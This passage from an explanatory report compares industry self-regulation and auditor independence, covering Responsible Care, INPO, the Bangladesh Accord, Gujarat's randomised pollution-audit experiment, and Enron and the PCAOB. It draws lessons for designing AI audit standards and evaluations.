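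Regulators also need to act on what investigators find. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the 737 MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March. China grounded the aircraft the day after the crash and the EU a day later, before the FAA did on 13 March.

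The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. Before lifting the grounding, it required Boeing to make MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, compare both sensors and to limit how often it could activate. It also required pilots to train in a simulator. When a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day.

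## Voluntary schemes in chemicals, nuclear power and garment factories

A manufacturer that fails public certification can lose the right to sell its product, but members of a voluntary scheme have to create the consequences of failure themselves. Chemical companies, nuclear power companies and clothing brands each set up such a scheme after a disaster. The consequences for members that fell short differed greatly between the three schemes.

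| | Responsible Care | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Clothing |
| Disaster | Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Rana Plaza collapse, 2013 |
| Who checked | Mostly the companies themselves, until 2005 | Engineers from the Institute and other plants | Independent inspectors |
| Who saw the results | The company and, in part, its trade association | The company and other members' chief executives | The public |
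| What a failing member risked | Gentle pressure | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance and government inspection | Arbitration for brands, and loss of orders for factories |

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public did not distinguish much between Union Carbide and its competitors, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada, a condition of membership.

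Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for the results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and using less office paper might count as a reduction.

Companies assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it expelled nobody. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because competition law restricts the penalties that rival companies can agree to impose on each other.

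*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Its data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

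A big plant usually emits more than a small one, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox allowed for both differences in four steps.

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They estimated how much each plant would normally emit, given its number of employees and its branch of the industry.
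3. They compared this estimate with the plant's actual emissions. A plant that emitted more than expected counted as relatively dirty.
4. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies' scores typically varied by about 0.8 points. This difference was small but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record before and after joining or leaving, so they were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

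The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside Responsible Care but only about 2 points among its members. One possible explanation is that the scheme drew critics' attention to non-members.

King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. Without them, a dirty company could join to improve its image, and a member could adopt the codes on paper and save the cost of cleaner production. Companies that were dirty for their size and products were more likely to join, which fits the first claim well. It is harder to prove that the lack of sanctions led members to adopt the codes only on paper. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully, and there was no version of the programme with sanctions for comparison.

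### Later evidence on Responsible Care

In later estimates for 1988 to 2001, membership of the programme appeared to raise a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants, but also to prevent between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. Sharing good practice may be enough to achieve a result that members already want. A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion that could destroy its plant, whereas its neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions.

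The association did become stricter. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, in 1996 it set a deadline of December 1999 for adopting all the practices and began giving a board committee the names of companies that were behind. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the association decided to rank its 191 members on parts of their performance and show them the ranking.

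From 2005, members also had to have outside auditors certify their management systems. But by 2002 only 25 per cent of the programme's requirements went beyond regulation, down from 87 per cent in 1988, according to Quality Digest.

Third-party certification does not appear to have had much effect on emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with others before and after the scheme introduced certification. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

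These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they are unsurprising, because the certifiers checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, and the programme still set no limit on emissions. Even so, the approach is spreading. The American Chemistry Council's *U.S. and Canada Chemistry Leaders Strengthen Responsible Care® through MOU* (2026) reports that Canada's chemical association agreed in February 2026 to make the American certification model the only one its members can use.

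Responsible Care had a clearer influence on the companies that transport and sell chemicals. Nash describes interviews at 16 chemical manufacturers. Some had done little more than write down their existing practices, but all 16 now demanded more from their distributors, and a few had dropped distributors that did not meet the programme's criteria.

The distributors' association then adopted stricter rules than the manufacturers had. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside checker, and later nine more for refusing on-site inspections. It kept their names secret, and it expelled them for avoiding the checks rather than for polluting. Still, distributors had a strong reason to cooperate, because the manufacturers could take their business elsewhere.

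### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and other nuclear companies faced stricter rules and public opposition as a result. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to inspect one another's plants. Every company that operates an American nuclear power plant belongs to it.

INPO's inspection teams include its own staff and experienced engineers on loan from other companies. They visit each plant about every two years, watch operators and maintenance crews at work, and examine how managers deal with problems. Their inspections are therefore a form of socio-technical evaluation. The team reports its criticisms privately to the company, and INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

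In a presentation at Stanford University, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed ways it holds companies to account, including blunt language, numerical grades, follow-up, industry pressure and insurance rates.

Much of the pressure comes from other chief executives. They must all attend a meeting on the plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The head of a poorly run plant therefore has to face people who understand the criticism and could suffer from an accident there. Michael Morris, who ran a large power company, told the publication that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units but knew less about some of his coal-fired ones.

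The nuclear companies jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. It takes INPO's grades into account when setting premiums, so a bad grade can cost a company money. Jack Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, argues that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

Devanney also points to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute. Each company therefore has a financial interest in its competitors' safety.

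INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO normally keeps its evaluations confidential, but King and Lenox note that it twice showed one to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

The two organisations also reinforced each other at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years, but this was not enough until the NRC closed it in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left.

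### Whether INPO made nuclear power safer

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, considers INPO a surprising success. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear and financial regulation, also credit INPO with thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. American plants have become more reliable. Ellis's figures show that from 2007 to 2014 the typical reactor could produce about 91 per cent of its maximum output.

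It is difficult to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the companies joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did. At the same time, the NRC introduced stricter rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning, and companies gained experience and closed some of their worst plants. Serious accidents are also so rare that a few decades without one prove little.

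Jeff Place of INPO gives most of the credit to the companies that run the plants and describes INPO as one of several organisations that helped (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

Secrecy also makes INPO harder to study. Confidential reports probably encourage engineers to admit mistakes, as confidential reporting does in aviation, but outsiders cannot check whether plants with poor grades later improved or whether the grades predicted trouble. The inspections have missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion in time to prevent the damage.

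### Factory audits before Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

Clothing brands had relied on private audits for years before Rana Plaza. On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. The factory had received a certificate about three weeks earlier under SA8000, a standard for working conditions written by the American organisation Social Accountability International. The standard covers fire safety as well as child labour, wages and working hours.

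The Italian certification company RINA had issued the certificate based on a local subcontractor's inspection. But the factory's barred windows and locked exits trapped people inside. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire after an extortion attempt. The arson does not excuse the certificate, because workers need to be able to escape any fire.

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers (Chua 2023, *International Accord Renewed for Record-Breaking 6 Years*). Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered workers back inside. TÜV Rheinland, which also certified PIP's breast implants, had audited one of the factories in the building in 2012. The audit covered working conditions but not the building's structure.

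Alford (2013), in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights*, written two days after the collapse, notes that labour groups had already spent months urging retailers to sign a binding agreement on inspections. The agreement needed four signatories to take effect, but only PVH and Tchibo had signed. No other company had joined them, even after a fire killed 112 people at the Tazreen Fashions factory in November 2012.

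After Rana Plaza, campaigners focused first on H&M and then on its competitors, according to the WSR Network's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020). The new agreement began in May 2013 with 43 companies from 13 countries. It had 67 companies by 4 July, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013).

### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

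The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between clothing companies and trade unions. The factories did not sign it, but the companies had to make them comply. The table lists its main terms.

| Clause | What it required |
|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | Three company and three union representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, appoint an independent safety inspector. They may not interfere with inspections or reports unless the inspector is clearly dishonest or incompetent. |
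| 9 and 10 | The inspector's staff examine every covered factory, if possible within two years. A brand's own inspections do not replace theirs. |
| 11 | The factory, the brands and workers' representatives get the report within two weeks. The public gets it within six weeks. |
| 12 and 13 | Brands make factories carry out repairs by fixed deadlines and keep paying workers for up to six months if repairs close the building. |
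| 15 | Workers can refuse to enter a building they reasonably believe is unsafe, without losing pay. |
| 21 | A brand warns a factory that does not cooperate, and stops buying from it if warnings fail. |
| 22 | Brands agree prices that make repairs affordable for their main suppliers, or help in other ways, such as with loans. |
| 23 | Brands maintain their orders from these suppliers for at least two years, as long as the business is commercially viable. |
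| 24 | Brands pay for the programme in proportion to their production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. |
| 5 | The committee decides disputes by majority vote. Either side can then go to binding arbitration, and courts can enforce the result. |

Clause 21 was a serious threat because many factories sold to several brands that had signed, so a factory that refused to install fire doors could lose most of its customers at once. On its own, the clause might have encouraged brands to abandon dangerous factories and leave the workers unemployed. Clauses 22 and 23 reduced that risk by making brands share responsibility for the cost and discouraging them from leaving early.

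These two clauses were also the vaguest. The Accord did not specify how much a brand had to pay or what made repairs "financially feasible". It published the names of the factories but kept secret which brands bought from each one, so campaigners who read about a dangerous building could not tell whose clothes were made there.

### Arbitration against two brands

Under binding arbitration, the two sides present their cases to private judges and must accept the decision. An international treaty, the New York Convention, lets the winner enforce that decision through national courts. The unions could therefore enforce a decision against a brand in the courts of its home country, even though the factories were in Bangladesh.

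The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) pointed out that the arbitration clause named no place of arbitration, governing law or set of arbitration rules. If a brand refused to arbitrate, the unions would not know which court could compel it.

The unions filed claims against two brands in July and October 2016. They accused both of failing to make factories complete repairs on time and to ensure that factories could afford them. They wanted the brands to put money for repairs into a protected account and to pay workers extra for the danger.

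Both brands denied the accusations. They agreed to arbitration rules for the cases but argued that the claims were premature because the committee had never decided them. In one case, the three company representatives had rejected the complaint and the three union representatives had supported it. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), the arbitrators let both cases go ahead. Otherwise, company representatives could have prevented any arbitration by voting together.

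The brands settled in December 2017 and January 2018, before a hearing planned for March. IndustriALL, one of the unions that brought the claims, describes the second settlement in *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). The brand paid $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for union work on pay and conditions. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory, which would cover little of the cost of structural repairs.

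The claim itself seems to have put pressure on the brand's suppliers. None had completed their repairs when the unions filed it. A year later, one factory had raised its share of completed repairs from about 50 per cent to more than 90 per cent, though many others were still near 50 per cent.

Both brands had met their settlement terms by June 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken the Accord, and the brands' names remain secret. The unions depended on a law firm that worked for free, and a smaller organisation with the same rights might not have been able to bring the cases.

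### Repairs and successor agreements

By January 2018 the Accord's inspectors had examined more than 1,800 factories and identified over 118,500 hazards. Factories had fixed 83 per cent of the hazards found in the first round of inspections, but only about 500 factories had finished at least 90 per cent of their repairs. The remaining work included important items such as fire alarms, sprinklers and structural reinforcement.

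The repairs are better evidence than the certificate at Ali Enterprises, because engineers checked specific hazards and published the results. But they do not show how much the arbitration clause contributed. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies refused to sign the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also inspected factories and dropped those that would not improve. Unions had no comparable right to take Alliance members to arbitration, yet the Alliance reported 93 per cent of repairs complete when it ended in 2018. Publication and loss of orders may therefore account for many of the repairs. However, the Alliance operated alongside the Accord, often in the same factories, so it probably benefited from the Accord's pressure.

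Brands and unions have replaced the Accord several times:

- The 2018 Transition Accord continued the programme with nearly 200 brands. It corrected the arbitration clause by naming The Hague as the seat and the Permanent Court of Arbitration as administrator.
- In 2020 a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in Bangladesh. Factory owners share control of it with brands and unions, which gives the companies under inspection a say in how it works.
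- The International Accord replaced the Transition Accord in 2021 and later expanded to Pakistan. Its 2023 version runs for three years and then renews automatically for three more.

The International Accord (2026) announced that 300 brands had signed the agreement by September 2026, the most so far, and that their suppliers in Bangladesh and Pakistan employed more than 3.4 million people.

The agreements leave many working conditions to ordinary audits. Swagath (2026), in *Pakistan wage audits failing to protect garment workers, report says*, describes audits that fail to protect Pakistani garment workers from underpayment. Underpayment can be harder to detect than a missing fire door because an employer can hide it in false records.

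### Why some schemes bound their members

All three schemes followed disasters, so a disaster alone cannot explain why two of them had real consequences and Responsible Care did not. A disaster may also lead to little action, as in Pakistan, which had no equivalent of the Accord for about ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire. Disasters did give campaigners and executives an opportunity, but they needed to have a proposal ready. Brands could sign the Accord quickly in May 2013 because unions and labour groups had already worked out much of an agreement.

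Concern for their shared reputation persuaded chemical companies to create Responsible Care, but it was not enough to make each company reduce its emissions, because a company could benefit from the industry's better public image without doing so. Nuclear companies, by contrast, shared the financial cost of an accident as well as the damage to their reputation. Campaigners in the clothing industry named H&M and then other brands, which made reputation less of a shared problem and gave each brand its own reason to sign.

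The threat of government action mattered most in nuclear power, where the regulator could close a plant. King and Lenox suggested that this threat, the small number of companies and the limited competition between them may explain INPO's success. Chemical companies also faced new laws, but these applied whether or not a company kept its promises under Responsible Care. The Accord relied on courts to enforce arbitration awards rather than on the threat of a law against the brands.

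King later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful schemes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially and revise their rules. The certification that American chemical companies introduced in 2005 provided impartial checks, but members had no emissions target to meet.

What a company loses by leaving also matters. A chemical manufacturer could resign from its association and keep operating, much as an AI company could have abandoned the White House commitments. A nuclear company would risk its insurance, and a chemical distributor might lose its suppliers. A clothing brand could not escape its obligations under the Accord while the contract lasted, but it could refuse to sign the next one, and the unions could not take that refusal to arbitration. When the Pakistan agreement came up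 for renewal in January 2026, four brands that buy there, including Hugo Boss and LPP, indicated that they did not intend to sign, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*.

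## Auditor independence in pollution control and company accounts

New York employers and the EU's largest online platforms choose and pay their own auditors. An experiment with pollution audits in India measured how much this distorts the results and tested an alternative. American companies can still choose who audits their accounts, but since 2002 the law has provided for a separate board to inspect the auditors' work.

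### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the later experiment.

The rules looked strict. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. No audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure.

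But the auditors depended on the plants for work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to both auditors and plants, a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Doing the work properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could also expect more customers.

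The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and paid them little attention. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because nobody acted on them. The court refused in 2010 and told the regulator to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives" (Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, 2016).

### A new way to assign and pay auditors

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the ordinary system. The new rules had four parts:

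1. Random assignment. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. Fixed pay. The auditor received 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, whatever the report said. Plants under the ordinary system paid about 24,000 on average.
3. Repeat measurements. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this could happen but not where or when.
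4. Pay for accuracy. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per plant. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. These checks did not affect anyone's pay, and the researchers did not tell the auditors about them. The results show how far ordinary audits differed from independent measurements.

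### How readings just below the limit exposed false reports

Suppose 100 plants are each allowed to emit up to 150 milligrams of particulates, such as soot and dust, per cubic metre of gas. The table applies to these plants the percentages that Duflo and colleagues found under the ordinary system.

| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Below 112.5 (well within the limit) | 20 plants | 22 plants |
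| 112.5 to 150 (just within the limit) | 73 plants | 19 plants |
| Above 150 (over the limit) | 7 plants | 59 plants |

Repeat measurements found 59 plants over the limit. The auditors had reported only seven, so they had reported at least 52 of the 59 as compliant.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the repeat measurements did not. The cluster alone would not prove dishonesty, because plants might have cleaned their emissions just enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too. Day-to-day variation in emissions can explain a mismatch at one plant, but chance would not push nearly all the auditors' errors in the plants' favour.

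Auditors who had not measured anything had good reason to invent a figure just below the limit. It made the plant appear to comply and probably drew less attention than an unusually clean result.

### Effects on reports and pollution

Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the ordinary system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Some remained, as particulate readings still clustered below the limit more than the repeat measurements did.

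In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so the rules did more than attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, reports a 28 per cent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

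The dirtiest plants improved most, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent above it. An honest report gave a plant a strong reason to clean up only if a serious penalty was likely to follow.

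The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements, and repeat measurements are less effective if plants can keep hiring lenient auditors. Reported pollution under the new rules fell during the year before accuracy pay began, then jumped when it did, which is some separate evidence for accuracy pay. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

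The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but their estimate of what plants spent on reducing pollution was incomplete. The new rules did not lead more plants to submit audits. About 30 per cent of the plants in each group filed none, although some may not have been required to.

### Extra inspections and poor targeting

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, reported a second experiment with an Indian environmental regulator. The experiment doubled the rate of official inspections for one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

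The researchers attributed this weak effect to poor targeting. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose themselves. Half of the plants normally received less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that officials targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

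The result fits the pattern of penalties in the audit experiment. An extra visit to a plant slightly over the limit may produce accurate information, but the regulator is unlikely to punish the plant severely. Extra visits therefore achieve little unless inspectors choose plants likely to have violations serious enough for the regulator to act on.

The two experiments support assigning auditors at random, which stops a plant from choosing a lenient one. They don't support selecting plants at random for most inspections, because that ignores what officials already know about pollution. However, this information was still poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could help officials decide where to send inspectors.

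### The parts that India adopted

The Gujarat regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but had to wait until 2015 for the High Court's permission. Software then began assigning auditors at random, and plants paid a fixed fee. 3ie found that by 2019 the regulator had still not introduced repeat measurements at the plants, and that its officials reviewed the reports themselves instead. Without repeat measurements, the regulator cannot directly detect a plausible reading that an auditor invented. The experiment does not show whether this partial version works as well as the full one.

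Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but did not adopt them. Neither had an existing audit system to change.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that assign registered auditors to projects at random. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company) among an auditor's tasks, so it is unclear how far random assignment will apply. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

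### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years. It had used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep losses and debts out of its accounts. In *Making environmental audits honest*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues cite the case as an example of auditors who knowingly overlooked a client's dubious accounts.

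Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, such as consulting. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from work on Enron's accounts.

Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had stopped auditing public companies and lost almost all its employees.

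Andersen's collapse left four large firms, which made it harder for the government to threaten another with closure.

### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The law made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors. The board has several powers that AI audit laws generally lack:

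- Registration. An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States.
- Standards. The board writes the rules for these audits, subject to the SEC's approval.
- Inspections. It inspects firms with more than 100 public company clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors select particular audits and examine the auditors' working papers.
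- Penalties. It can fine firms and individuals, suspend them or ban them from auditing public companies. In April 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over widespread cheating in internal training tests.

Listed companies and securities brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm cannot choose its inspector or threaten to take its business elsewhere.

The act let companies keep choosing their auditors, but moved the decision from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen had supported making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it.

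The inspections are less transparent than the audits they examine. The board's reports do not name the companies whose audits were deficient. The board must also keep its criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects the weaknesses within a year. This gives firms a reason to fix problems, but investors may never learn about them.

KPMG undermined the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's inspections of its audits by hiring former board employees and using leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then reviewed and revised some of the working papers before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over this and cheating on training tests.

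### Whether inspections improved company audits

The evidence for the board is less direct than the evidence from Gujarat because the board was not introduced through a randomised experiment. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the act. Firms that left appeared to do worse audits than those that stayed. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that the company might not survive, which suggests that these auditors were stricter.

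*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) with those in countries that refused them. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a company might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries differed in other ways, but this comparison is more informative than one of American audits before and after 2002, when many rules changed at once.

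Investors also seem to have trusted accounts more. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after a company's auditor came under the inspection system. Firms entered the system at different times, which helped separate its effect from general market changes. The stronger reaction shows that investors found the figures more credible, but it does not prove that the figures were more accurate.

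Even after two decades of inspections, auditors often lacked enough evidence for their opinions. The table shows the share of inspected audits with this deficiency.

| Year of inspection | Deficient audits |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

At the American firms of the four largest networks, the rate fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024. A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The board selects many audits because it considers them risky, so these percentages overstate how common deficient audits are in general. They still show that inspectors regularly find poor work that a published audit opinion would not reveal.

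The board's own independence is limited. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down rules that had protected its members from dismissal, so the SEC can remove them at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. The board's chair left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members. The board's budget for 2026 was about 9 per cent smaller than for 2025.

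Supporters of abolition argued that the SEC could do the same work without a separate organisation. Opponents feared the loss of experienced inspectors and weaker supervision. For AI, the dispute shows that the body supervising auditors can still face political pressure even when the auditors are protected from the companies they audit.

### Proposals for AI auditors

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health to find lessons for AI. It argues that qualified outsiders, including auditors a company has not hired, should have legally protected access to the company's systems. Without that protection, a company can refuse to cooperate or threaten researchers with legal action. In 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising.

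They also proposed a national system for reporting incidents, to help auditors decide where to look, and an oversight board to accredit auditors and check their conduct. Like Diakopoulos, they thought someone must also act on an audit's findings, as the regulator in Gujarat did with the dirtiest plants.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, propose a permanent board to write standards for AI audits and revise them with help from developers, auditors, regulators and people harmed by AI. They argue that fixed standards are "actively harmful" because competing standards cause confusion and systems change quickly. ChatGPT, for instance, gained a new underlying model, image recognition and image generation in less than a year.

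The board would have auditors examine how a company develops and monitors its systems as well as the finished product. Auditors could work inside the company under confidentiality agreements, but those agreements would be public. Auditors would also have to report safety failures that the company fixed during the audit. Otherwise, a company could use the audit as free testing and present a clean result to the public.

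Manheim and colleagues compare their proposal to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rules for companies' accounts but does not inspect auditors. An AI standards board that only issued guidance would need a regulator to check whether auditors followed it. Including developers would give the board technical knowledge but could also let the industry control it. Manheim and colleagues admit their proposal would not remove this risk by itself.

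They also warn that a numerical limit encourages companies to get as close to it as possible. In Gujarat, the limit led auditors to invent readings just below it, but it also helped researchers detect the deception. A general principle such as "avoid unreasonable pollution" would have been harder to game with a single number but much harder to enforce. An AI board could keep some measures fixed for comparison and change others as systems develop.

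### Social effects without an agreed measure

Two teams can measure emissions from the same chimney with the same equipment, and an accountant can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company holds. Many social effects of AI have no equally settled measure, so it is harder to tell whether an auditor was dishonest or used a different method.

| Question | What a second evaluator could repeat | What might remain in dispute |
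|---|---|---|
| How much soot does a plant emit? | The measurement | Normal variation between visits |
| Does a hiring program pass men and women at similar rates? | The calculation, using the same records | How to treat missing data and how large a gap is acceptable |
| Do recruiters ignore low-scoring applications? | The analysis of usage logs | How long someone must look at an application to have considered it |
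| Does a chatbot make users emotionally dependent? | A survey using the same questions | What counts as dependence and whether the chatbot caused it |

Suppose one evaluator classes people as dependent on a chatbot if they use it for more than three hours a day, and finds that 3 per cent are. Another asks users whether losing access would distress them and gets 11 per cent. Both may have worked carefully. No one could fairly calculate a bonus for accuracy without first deciding which measure was right. Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other would encourage them to use the same method even if it missed the harm.

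Accountants also had to negotiate their measures, which narrows the contrast with AI evaluation. Enron could book estimated profits from long-term contracts years before it received the money, so even detailed accounting rules left room for judgement. AI evaluators could agree on a survey and use it every year, which would make changes easier to detect. But the survey could still leave out an effect nobody had anticipated, and Manheim and colleagues stress that societal impacts are hard to predict.

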